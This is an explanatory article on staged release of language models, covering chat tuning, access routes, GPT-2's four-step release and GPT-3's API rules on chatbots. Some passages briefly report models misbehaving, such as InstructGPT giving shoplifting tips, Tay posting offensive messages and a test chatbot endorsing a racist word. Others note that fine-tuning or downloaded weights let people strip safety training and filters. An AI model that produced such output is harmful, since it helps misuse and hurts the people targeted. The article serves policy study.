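# Staged release of language models, and whether a chat interface counts as a significant release

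## What is released when a language model is released

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Companies usually release these models in stages. A company may first show a model to a few researchers, then sell access to programmers, then open a web page where anyone can chat with it, then publish the model's files for download. Each step is a release because it lets new people use the model or lets people use it in a new way. Governments, company boards and researchers disagree about which steps are significant, meaning serious enough to call for notice, testing or review beforehand.

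ChatGPT is hard to classify as a major or minor release. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI opened a free web page where people could chat with the model. OpenAI (2022) called it a research preview and described the model as a sibling of InstructGPT, a line of models that outside developers had been using for nearly two years. ChatGPT was built from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year, and VentureBeat covered the chatbot at launch as "another part of the GPT-3.5 series". After ChatGPT became hugely popular, Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time of the launch, said that the directors had no advance notice and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", as the South China Morning Post reported. The directors who came after her answered that the underlying model had already been available for more than eight months. Both statements can be true,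 and whether the launch was a major release depends on what the chat interface added and which model it was added to.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but released only a much smaller version, the first of four sizes it published over nine months. It released GPT-3 in 2020 through an API for developers and ChatGPT in 2022 as a public website. Competitors have since released their own chat interfaces, and companies such as Meta and DeepSeek have published models for download. In 2026, some developers have again limited their strongest models to selected users.

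### From base model to chat-tuned model

A language model is trained on text, most of it from the web. It takes in a passage, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, so that the correct token becomes more probable. After trillions of tokens the developer has a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and treats a question like any other text. As Barolo explains in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), the model produces a page by predicting a token, adding it to the page and predicting again.

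A lecture slide from Linköping University reproduces an OpenAI example in which the user asks for the moon landing to be explained to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3, a base model, responded with four more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. The web contains many lists like that, so adding more items was a reasonable continuation. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further, explained that some people travelled to the moon, photographed it and shared the photographs with everyone at home.

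*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the further training. Forty contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 more prompts, and OpenAI trained a second program, a reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly.

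OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same method as InstructGPT but used different data, including whole conversations in which trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's parts. The result is a chat-tuned model, which is a base model trained further to answer in conversation. One of OpenAI's examples compares the two models on a trick question about Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT described how excited he was to visit, while ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506 and then answered the question as a hypothetical.

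It is hard to say how much of InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 counts as new ability. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT's output 85 percent of the time. The figure fell to 71 percent when Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt containing worked examples to push it towards following instructions. Tuning the final version took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one such unit is a day's work at a million billion operations a second), against 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) accordingly presents tuning as something that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that users found difficult to draw out by prompting. That reading fits the drop to 71 percent, and also the fact that the untuned GPT-3 answered a question about a piece of computer code in the same study about half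 the time. But it applies to users who knew how to prompt, who could get some of InstructGPT's behaviour from GPT-3. A newcomer who asked GPT-3 a question was liable to get a list of exercises instead of an answer.

Newer base models behave the same way. When Barolo gave the same instruction to two versions of Ministral 3B, a recent small model, the base version treated it as text to complete. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when given prompts in chat format, which uses special markers to separate the speakers. Only the later training gives those markers a function. An untuned model with a chat window would therefore make a poor chatbot, so adding a chat interface nearly always means adding chat tuning as well, unless the model has already had it.

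A company that offers only the chat-tuned version of a model has not released the base model, which some researchers want. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared base models with their tuned counterparts across several families and found that the base version predicted human behaviour better in almost every pairing. Base models can be hard to get from companies that keep their weights private. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) relied on davinci-002 as the last available model in its family that had not gone through reinforcement learning.

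### Instructions, filters and the routes to a model

The operator usually adds two more layers between the tuned model and the user. System instructions are text placed ahead of the user's words, normally out of sight, to set the model's role, tone and limits. Filters are separate programs that check the model's input or output. ChatGPT launched with a filter that warned about or blocked some kinds of unsafe content, and OpenAI expected it to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content. An operator can change either layer without retraining the model, so two products with identical weights can behave differently, and a product can change without notice. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that an interface can hide such layers and so distort a user's impression of the model, which makes releases harder to compare.

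The public cannot use any of this until the company provides access. An API (application programming interface) lets developers' programs send text to a model that stays on the company's computers. A chat interface is a page or app where anyone can talk to a model without writing code. Open weights are parameters that a developer has published for download, so people can run the model wherever they choose. Developers can publish weights without the training data, so Barolo reserves "open source" for the few projects, such as the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, that also publish their data and code.

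The prices in the table come from Solaiman and colleagues and date from early 2025.

| Layer | Who can use it | Skill and money | What the developer sees | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Staff, and outsiders if the developer opens a route | Skill in writing text for the model to continue | Depends on the route | Depends on the route |
| Chat tuning | The same people, and now novices too | Plain language | Depends on the route | Yes, on its own servers |
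| System instructions and filters | The operator sets them; users meet their effects | Little, and no retraining | Whatever the filters flag | Yes, at any time, on its own servers |
| API | Developers with an account | Some programming; for GPT-4, $10 per million tokens sent and $30 per million received | Requests, tied to an account | Yes, one account at a time or for everyone |
| Chat interface | Anyone online, within age and country limits | No technical skill; often free up to a limit | Conversations, usually tied to an account | Yes |
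| Open weights | Anyone who can download and run them | Technical set-up; a personal computer for small models, $200,000 or more in chips for the largest | Nothing, if the model runs on private machines | No |

The last column shows why the order of steps matters. With an API or a chat page, a company that discovers misuse can block the user, limit the rate of requests, tighten a filter or shut the service down. This control is incomplete, because thieves steal API keys, and customers who are allowed to fine-tune a hosted model can remove its safety training, sometimes without intending to. Once people have downloaded the model, the company can do far less. Hosting sites can take the files down, which reduces their spread, but existing copies keep working, and anyone who has one can switch off the filters.

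Developers also don't always choose when a model's weights become public. In 2022, Stability AI first released its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days (Solaiman, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023). High running costs limit who can use a model once its weights are public, but only to a degree. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each. However, DeepSeek published smaller models derived from its reasoning model R1, and one of them runs on a personal computer.

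Solaiman ranks these routes by openness, from fully closed systems through hosted pages, APIs and downloads to fully open ones. A hosted page sits nearer the closed end than an API does, because a visitor can only type and read, while a developer can test the model systematically and build on it. Adding a chat window to a model already available through an API therefore makes it no more open. However, Solaiman also cites ChatGPT as a hosted system whose ease of use brings in a broader public and raises concern about misuse. The scale doesn't capture the size of that public, because it measures how much outsiders can examine and how much control the developer keeps.

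### Five senses of a significant release

People who call a release major, or deny it, may have any of five things in mind.

One thing a release can provide is new capability, meaning that the system performs tasks the developer's earlier releases could not perform even for skilled users. By this definition chat tuning adds little, because, as OpenAI said, it unlocks abilities the model already had. It adds much more if capability is measured by what an untrained person can get done.

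A release has new reach when it makes a model available to more people or to different kinds of people. For most of the InstructGPT project, OpenAI chose its API users from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the group towards the company's networks. A free public page lets people use a model without joining a waiting list or knowing how to program.

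A release can also create new ways to cause harm, which do not simply follow from the first two senses. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 replied with more questions, including one about getting away with murder, while InstructGPT gave tips. The researchers attributed InstructGPT's answer to training that favoured helpfulness, and OpenAI conceded that models which follow instructions may be easier to misuse. An interface can also make misuse easier without any change to the model. Solaiman and colleagues cite apps that put a simple front end on image generators, which people, including minors, have used to make intimate images of others without consent. However, OpenAI also credited human feedback with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful output. A chat release may therefore lower the risk in each conversation but raise the total risk if the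 number of conversations grows enough.

The fourth sense is the effect on competitors. Rivals may respond by rushing out a product, copying a method or publishing weights. Evidence of demand can be enough to prompt them, even if the release contains nothing technically new. Competitors' abilities can also influence a developer's decision to release. In May 2019, OpenAI released a larger version of GPT-2 partly because it believed many others could already train something similar.

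Finally, a release can trigger duties under a law, a contract or a company's own policy. These duties depend on how the rule is worded. In early 2022 OpenAI reviewed its customers' applications before they went live, so a new product could require a review even if the underlying model had not changed. A rule that applied only to newly trained models would not have covered that product.

Alder, an invented company, has sold a chat-tuned model through an API to 5,000 developers for a year. In March it puts the same model, with the same instructions and filters, on a free web page, and by summer 30 million people have used it. The web page adds no new capability but greatly increases the model's reach, even allowing for people who had already used the model through a customer's app. The effect on harm is hard to judge, because the model can do nothing it could not do in February, but far more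 people are trying things with it and Alder's staff can read only a small fraction of the conversations. Two rivals bring their own launches forward. Alder's policy requires a safety review whenever it releases a newly trained model, so the web page needs none. In April Alder gives a newly trained chemistry model to forty vetted scientists, and that release needs a full review under the same policy.

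## GPT-2 and the idea of releasing a model in stages

Alder, the invented company, gave more and more people access to one unchanged model. With GPT-2, OpenAI instead released a larger model at each step, and anyone could download it. Either approach can be a staged release, which means widening access in planned steps, with time between them to learn and adjust. The learning is essential. If a company opens a website a year after its API because the website took a year to build, it has staged the release only if it used that year to learn things that could have changed the next step.

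### What a developer can stage

In May 2019 OpenAI defined staged release as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". The time between releases was meant to let people examine the models, discuss their effects on society and see what each release had led to. This definition covers only model size, so it fits GPT-2 but not most later cases. A developer can also stage the mode of access, the audience or the safeguards, and can change each of these independently.

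Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's study of the GPT-2 release, also devised the scale of openness that runs from fully closed, like DeepMind's language model Gopher, to fully open, like EleutherAI's GPT-J, whose training data was also released. One of its six levels is staged release, which is an odd addition because staging is a schedule, while the other five levels describe how much access people have. Solaiman put GPT-2 there because of how OpenAI first released it, and noted that it might now count as downloadable. Treating staging as movement along the other five levels is simpler. For example, OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 went from a hosted page to an API after seven months.

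Solaiman treats the audience as a separate choice between gated access, for selected people, and public access. A developer can gate a web page, an API or a download, but gating works badly for downloads because researchers pass files around. A company can also change its safeguards, for example by loosening a filter or raising a usage limit for people who already have access.

Different kinds of staged release produce different evidence. A developer that publishes a small model first learns how the public uses a weaker system, but has to guess how people would use a stronger one. The GPT-2 release mostly involved guesses of this kind. If a developer instead gives its full model to a few hundred vetted users, it learns how they use that model but has to guess how the public will behave. Adding a chat interface to a model that programmers already use also involves a guess about the public.

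### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model on 8 million web pages, and the largest version could stay coherent for a page or more. Getting a good sample took a few tries, though about half the samples were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit. The model also sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It therefore published the smallest version and withheld the larger ones, the training data and the training code. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that a few news outlets got limited access to a demonstration.

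The February announcement contained no timetable for the larger models. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It introduced staged release by name only in May, together with a second mechanism, sharing the larger versions with selected partners.

| 2019 | Model published | Published with it |
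|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and both sets of figures are still in circulation.)

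In May OpenAI judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the largest. It had considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, how much human help that took, how soon others might publish something similar, and how much demand there was for good uses. It did not say how it weighed these factors or what result would have stopped the release.

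The findings OpenAI published with the August release were mostly reasons for caution. It reported that readers found GPT-2's text almost as convincing as newspaper articles and that the text was hard to detect. It still planned to publish the largest model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change the plan. By November other groups had published larger models, but OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its original plan so that future developers would have a test case of a complete staged release.

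### What the partners and the monitoring found

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* is OpenAI's fullest account of those nine months. In it, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe partnerships with four institutions. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism studied how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the output of versions trained further on specialised text.

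Partners got the model itself, access through a secure interface, or both. The standard agreement limited them to approved research and barred them from passing the model on. They had to report every four weeks and submit any manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her co-author Miles McCain ran the credibility studies. In an early survey, 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. However, a person had selected the samples, which biased the result in the model's favor. For a follow-up study, they used 300 stories from each of the three larger versions, cleaned only by automatic methods. Every story began from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. Two hundred people per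 model read one story each and rated it for believability, accuracy and clarity, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

The 355-million model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the 1.5-billion model 6.91. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant. Many readers noticed errors but still cited the story's plausibility as a reason to believe it. One reader of the 355-million model's story objected that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some readers suspected fake news, but nobody wrote that a machine was the author.

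OpenAI took the small gap between the top two models as a reason to publish the largest. This comparison was relevant because the 774-million-parameter model was already public, and it scored 6.72 against the largest model's 6.91. In February, the relevant comparison would have been with the smallest model, which the follow-up study did not include. Staging can make every step look small because each release becomes the baseline for the next. An argument that a chatbot adds little to a model developers already have also uses the previous release as its baseline.

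To detect GPT-2's output, OpenAI first used a simple classifier based on words and word pairs. On text sampled without restrictions, it was right 88 percent of the time for the smallest model but only 74 percent for the largest, where guessing would give 50 percent. By November OpenAI had trained a neural network that was about 95 percent accurate on the largest model's text. In August, OpenAI had written that a working detector would probably need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. If 100 posts out of 10,000 are machine-written and a detector classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly, it flags 95 machine posts and 495 human ones, so about five in six of the flagged posts are human-written.

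The Middlebury team trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist texts, and had each resulting model complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. The models quickly picked up the vocabulary and positions of their sources. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had built a detector for their own language model, Grover, but it missed most of this text. However, it almost never mislabelled human writing as machine-generated, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from one network of accounts could justify suspicion.

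OpenAI also watched forums known for disinformation and organised hatred. It sorted possible misusers into unskilled people, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-backed hackers. People on the forums discussed misusing GPT-2 but showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI found no clear cases of people sharing malicious code and only a few explicit plans for misuse. This is decent evidence about amateurs on public forums but, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged, weak evidence about well-funded groups, since they do not plan in public. The company also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

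### Did the argument for staging hold?

OpenAI never set out its case as a formal argument, but the case needs something like these premises:

1. What people learn from the smaller models also applies to the larger ones.
2. The developer and others use the delay to learn or prepare.
3. Nobody else publishes an equivalent model in the meantime.
4. The developer can still change or cancel the final step.

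GPT-2 gives only mixed support to the idea that studying small models helps people understand large ones. The bias tests found no significant difference between the two largest versions on gender, race or religion, so results for one would have applied to the other. But while detectors trained on a large model's output worked well on smaller models, detectors trained on a small model's output did worse on larger ones. This is a problem for staged release, because the small model comes out first. OpenAI worked around it by giving partners the large models directly and publishing samples from all four sizes in May. Much of what it learned about the largest model therefore came from controlled access to that model, not from the public releases of smaller ones.

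The delay produced the credibility studies, the extremism experiments, the detectors and the template agreement, and Grover's developers also chose to release their model in increments. But the negotiations with partners were extensive, and the Oregon and Texas projects were still under way when OpenAI published the last model. OpenAI also hoped that the public would use the time to become more sceptical of what it read. It offered no measurement of whether this happened, and nine months is a short time for such a change.

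Two replications by students tested whether rivals would hold off on releasing their own models. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish a full-sized copy on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking to other researchers, he decided against it. His copy was also much worse than he had thought. His later *Addendum* reports that on three standard tests of text prediction, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, and his model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He believed the faults were easy to fix, and worried that even a poor model could save someone else much of the cost of training a good one.

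In August 2019, after OpenAI had published the 774-million-parameter model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, worked with colleagues to release a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2* reports results similar to GPT-2's on most tests. The two students had no previous experience of language modelling. They adapted Grover's code, rebuilt the training data from links on Reddit, and used about $50,000 worth of computing that Google provided. They argued that if two students could do this, a great many other people could too, so OpenAI's delay protected nobody. In 2023 people were still downloading their dataset nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

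The gap stayed open for about six months, mainly because people chose not to close it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-sized version. Such restraint can work, but only until one capable group disagrees. OpenAI had acknowledged in February that others could reproduce the model, and claimed only that its approach would limit how many did so at first and allow time for discussion. The replications are consistent with that claim, but they refute any stronger claim that withholding kept the full-sized model from the public until November.

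It is harder to say whether the final step was open to change. OpenAI controlled the 1.5-billion-parameter model until November and could have withheld it, but never stated what finding would make it do so. OpenAI released the model even though the Middlebury team had shown that extremists could adapt it and the detector fell short of the accuracy OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI may have been right that these findings didn't justify withholding a model when a near-equivalent was already public. But a plan with no stated stopping condition is hard to distinguish from a plan to release everything slowly. The earlier steps were final in any case, since OpenAI could not recall weights that people had downloaded.

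Staging might have prevented misuse of GPT-2, or the model might have been too weak to be worth misusing. The Brown model supports the second explanation, since it gave the public a full-sized system more than two months before OpenAI finished its staged release, and no visible wave of abuse followed. Solaiman and colleagues, who found little misuse, noted that getting a language model to produce convincing template messages consistently was still difficult without much human oversight. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, returned to the subject five years later and cited a saying from finance that a person can be right about what will happen and still badly wrong about when (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). By then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20.

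### The critics of 2019

Academic AI researchers reacted badly from the start. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported two common complaints: that the model was nothing special and did not deserve press coverage, and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract attention. Wired ran a headline about a text generator "too dangerous to make public", and the Guardian ran one telling readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the attempt at a gradual release but questioned the fanfare.

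OpenAI could fairly reply that its announcement had been more tentative than the headlines. But in the company's own report, Solaiman and colleagues attributed the forum discussions about misusing GPT-2 to the media attention that followed the first release. When a developer announces that a model is too risky to publish, potential misusers learn that it may be worth having.

Critics also objected that secrecy harmed research, including research on defence. Nolan mentions an open letter in which an AI publication urged OpenAI to release the model because its importance outweighed the risks. Grover's developers had found that their largest model detected Grover text with 92 percent accuracy, and argued that publishing strong text generators would therefore help people defend against them. Gokaslan and colleagues gave the same reason for publishing their copy. OpenAI replied, in part, that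 its best detector was a modified version of RoBERTa, a language model that is not designed to generate text, and that it outperformed detectors of the same size built from GPT-2. Defenders therefore needed samples of GPT-2's output more than the model itself, and OpenAI had published samples in May. This is a good answer for detection, but it does less for researchers who wanted to study how the model worked inside.

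The complaints are in some tension, because if GPT-2 was nothing special, withholding it did researchers little harm. A critic can hold both views by arguing that the main harm was the precedent, since a field used to sharing its models might stop. Solaiman later surveyed releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that developers closed or restricted language models more often after GPT-2. She suggests that stronger models may need more safeguards, and also notes how many large companies had become able to build such models and keep them closed.

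The arrangement also made OpenAI the gatekeeper. It chose the partners and the journalists, and its agreement gave it a veto over what partners published. Solaiman and colleagues conceded much of this, writing that private sharing should not put researchers with little computing power at too great a disadvantage and that negotiating each agreement separately would not scale. They suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them several models on the same terms. Clark defended the experiment by telling MIT Technology Review that anyone who hoped to handle artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks) well would need many past examples, and that OpenAI was creating some.

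### A trained model without an interface

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages of increasing size, but it did not stage how easy the model was to use. Running the published files took some programming skill, at least until outsiders built web pages for them, as Adam King did with Talk to Transformer in 2019. Solaiman and colleagues compared language models with the DeepFakes app, which swaps faces in video, and LOIC, a program that floods websites with traffic. In both cases an easy interface had let unskilled people do harm. The researchers called the equivalent for text a substantial threat, though they could not predict when it would arrive.

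They made a related point about Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew after users taught it to post offensive messages. They wrote that GPT-2 was less exposed to that attack because it was "a trained model and not a complete interface". They added that users could still feed it malicious prompts, and that future products would need designs that accounted for hostile users.

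OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2, and was reassured partly because the people who talked about abusing it did not know how to use it. An interface that anyone can operate removes that reassurance, even if the model stays the same. Solaiman and colleagues expected this, and wrote that better tools would narrow the gap between unskilled and skilled attackers without eliminating it. But this was a forecast, and they were thinking mainly of tools for producing text in bulk from a model with no safeguards, not of a chat page that refuses some requests and keeps a record of its users. Still, a developer cannot assume that evidence from skilled users, or from failed attempts by unskilled ones, will hold once the model becomes easy to use.

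### The dispute over what GPT-2 showed

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, explains that the company used to imagine artificial general intelligence arriving in one sudden jump. On that view, a developer can only prepare for the jump by practising on present systems, treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI gave its handling of GPT-2 as the example. By 2025 it expected progress to be continuous, so it concluded that the way to make the next system safe was to release the current one and learn from its use. It calls this policy iterative deployment.

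Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and second author on the 2019 report, accused the company of rewriting history. In a reply quoted by Nolan, he wrote that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said that none of the caution had rested on a belief in sudden jumps. He was more worried about how OpenAI might use the story. He thought that, in the passage, OpenAI treated concerns as alarmist and required overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone acted on them, which he called a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

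The documents of 2019 mostly support Brundage about motives. OpenAI said it was worried about spam, fake news and impersonation, and it released the models one at a time while looking for evidence of harm. OpenAI had given much the same account as Brundage a year earlier. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had been unsure whether GPT-2 could serve malicious purposes, had tried a staged release as an experiment, and had published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. But Clark's remark about needing historical examples shows that practising for artificial general intelligence was part of the thinking in 2019. This doesn't contradict Brundage, since a person can want practice without expecting a sudden jump, but it does make OpenAI's version less of an invention than he suggested. "100% consistent" is also too strong, because OpenAI set no timetable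 in February and each stage released files that nobody could take back, whereas a company that deploys a model on its own servers can correct its mistakes.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, defends the caution on other grounds. He argues that nobody in February 2019 knew what the full model would do in public, so the worry was not foolish just because little happened. He adds that releasing in steps lets a developer test its fears while it can still turn the system off. For GPT-2, that was true only of the sizes OpenAI had not yet published. Mowshowitz also quotes an earlier version of OpenAI's passage, in which the company "didn't release" GPT-2. The page now reads "initially didn't release", which is more accurate.

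Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each differs only slightly from the last. He doubted that OpenAI could count on this, because some of its systems might differ greatly from their predecessors. That had already happened with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for the largest GPT-2 model.

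## GPT-3: access through an API, and the rules on chatbots

In June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3 through an API, which it described as its first commercial product, and gave customers access gradually. It never published the model's weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API instead. Sales would help pay for research, and the largest models were so expensive to run that hardly anyone except larger companies could have used the weights. The company also wanted to be able to respond to misuse, since it could not predict what people would do with the model and could not withdraw it once the weights were public. OpenAI wrote that it felt "inherently safer" to start with an API and widen access over time.

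Every API request reaches OpenAI's machines with a key that identifies the account, so the company can read and filter the traffic, update the model and cancel a customer's key. The API also let OpenAI stage GPT-3's release by widening the audience and loosening the rules on its use. Customers could use the full model from the start, whereas OpenAI had released GPT-2 to the public one size at a time.

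### Structured access

This arrangement is called structured access, which Shevlane (2022) defined in *Structured Access* as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. The controls should prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends harm, and stop the user from getting around them by modifying or copying the system.

A developer needs both kinds of control. If it doesn't want people to use its model for medical diagnosis, it can remove medical text from the training data, or vet customers and turn away anyone who plans to diagnose patients. Neither measure helps much if customers have the weights and can retrain the model or share it. Shevlane therefore did not count GPT-2 as structured access, and added that a smaller model is worse at everything, not only at harmful tasks. Shevlane compared structured access to the way laboratories print DNA to order, where the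 laboratory screens the order and sends the customer the DNA but keeps the machine.

The objection that OpenAI had made itself the gatekeeper of GPT-2 applied more strongly to GPT-3, because OpenAI now wrote the rules, judged applications against them and earned money from those it approved. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules and companies could apply them, much as shops apply the law against selling alcohol to children. He also doubted that publishing weights spreads power. Each user can use the model as they like but gets no say in how others use it, and people who already have power may benefit most. Making handcuffs widely available, he pointed out, does not give everyone the power of arrest. This is a fair reply to anyone who equates open weights with democracy, but it doesn't justify leaving the decisions to the company. Outside rules might justify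 that, but nobody had written any for GPT-3 in 2020, and developers OpenAI turned down had nobody else to appeal to.

Structured access also limits outside research. Few researchers had a key to GPT-3, and those who did could put questions to the model but could not look inside it. In September 2020 OpenAI wrote that its academic programme had tens of thousands of applicants and was starting with "a very limited number of researchers". It gave priority to work on fairness and representation, so it influenced what outsiders studied as well as who got access. The company was also "constantly upgrading" its technology, which is good for customers but makes experiments harder to repeat. Shevlane suggested two options that GPT-3's early users did not have. A developer could run researchers' analysis tools on the private model and send back the results, or it could give trusted researchers deeper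 access.

### From private beta to open sign-up

OpenAI opened the API in four steps.

| Date | What OpenAI changed | What a developer still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2020 | Opened the API as a private beta | Apply for access, then get approval before an app went live |
| 18 November 2021 | Ended the waiting list in supported countries | Get approval before an app went live |
| 25 October 2022 | Let developers launch without waiting for approval | Submit the app and follow the policies |
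| 9 November 2022 | Stopped requiring developers to register apps | Follow the policies |

Both 2022 dates appear in the change log of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). The log goes back only to February 2021 and has no entry for the waiting list, so the first two dates come from the company's announcements at the time.

For more than two years, a customer could experiment with GPT-3 but could not open an app to the public until OpenAI had reviewed it. Developers had to fill in a pre-launch form describing their users, how much text a user could enter and receive, and the safeguards they had built. They also had to send a short video of the app handling several inputs, at least one of them irrelevant or inappropriate. OpenAI usually replied within two business days, but Tingiris (2021) warned in *Exploring GPT-3* that the only way for developers to know whether OpenAI would allow an app was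 to go through the process.

When OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list, it credited progress on safeguards, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions better. In autumn 2022 it went further and moved the main check from before launch to afterwards. It replaced the old form with one that let developers launch as soon as they submitted it, provided that the app followed the policies and sent an identifier for each user. Two weeks later it dropped registration too and relied on automated and manual monitoring. ChatGPT opened three weeks after that, but the log contains no reason for the timing and no link between the two events.

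From 20 November 2026, OpenAI again requires prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, but not for apps that only use a model to power their own features.

### What OpenAI told developers about chatbots

OpenAI's reviewers considered, among other things, how "open-ended" an app was, meaning how easily users could generate large amounts of text on any subject. OpenAI thought open-ended apps were especially prone to misuse. Shevlane noted that the company wanted to keep developers from building a general chatbot on GPT-3 but would probably accept one that answered only mathematics questions. A developer could build the mathematics bot by placing a few examples before the user's question, including one in which the bot declines to name a presidential candidate.

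In *Safety guidance*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer quoted the company's guidelines for social chatbots. OpenAI occasionally approved such bots if they were not meant as companions and the developer could reliably keep them to a few topics. It banned flirtatious, romantic and sexual bots, and set a "very high bar" for general friendship bots. An OpenAI employee told the developer that open-ended chatbots were "a disallowed use case", though a later reply said only that the bar would be high.

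In its guidance to developers, OpenAI said it refused open-ended conversation because people might become attached to the bot, misuse it, or turn to it for medical or legal advice. Its documentation, excerpted in another thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, also listed the risks that a system might give wrong information to someone in a medical emergency, encourage self-harm, spread prejudice or incite violence. Many of these risks can arise in any app that writes text, but in a conversation a person may also trust the bot, confide in it and return the next day. Attachment is the clearest example of a risk that conversation adds, since few people grow attached to a tool for writing advertisements.

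Some developers found the rules arbitrary. One argued that a character in a game could hardly mislead anyone about a real emergency, and that the ban on romance protected OpenAI's reputation more than it protected users. OpenAI had also changed the rules when this developer's team was halfway through building an app, and no longer allowed the app. Another developer in the same thread had an experience that supported the rules. Their test chatbot, running without content filters, gave good advice about visiting Hawaii and then said it was not racist to use a racist word.

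OpenAI made exceptions. Replika, a company that makes companion chatbots, was among the firms that tried the API before its launch, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*. One developer reported in *using GPT-3?*, also on the developer forum, that OpenAI had approved an open-ended friendship bot after the developer almost eliminated offensive output and wrote fixed responses for certain topics. This account comes from one person, but it fits the guidelines as quoted, which set a high bar for friendship bots without banning them.

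### Project December

The best-known dispute over these rules involved Jason Rohrer, an American game designer. In 2020 he built Project December, a website where people could chat with characters that ran on GPT-3. The model only completes text, as Rohrer explained to DevNews, but his design turned the completions into a conversation. Visitors could talk to a ready-made character, such as the friendly Samantha, or design their own. Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica* recounts how one visitor, Joshua Barbeau, who was grieving for his girlfriend, Jessica Pereira, made a chatbot that imitated her eight years after her death.

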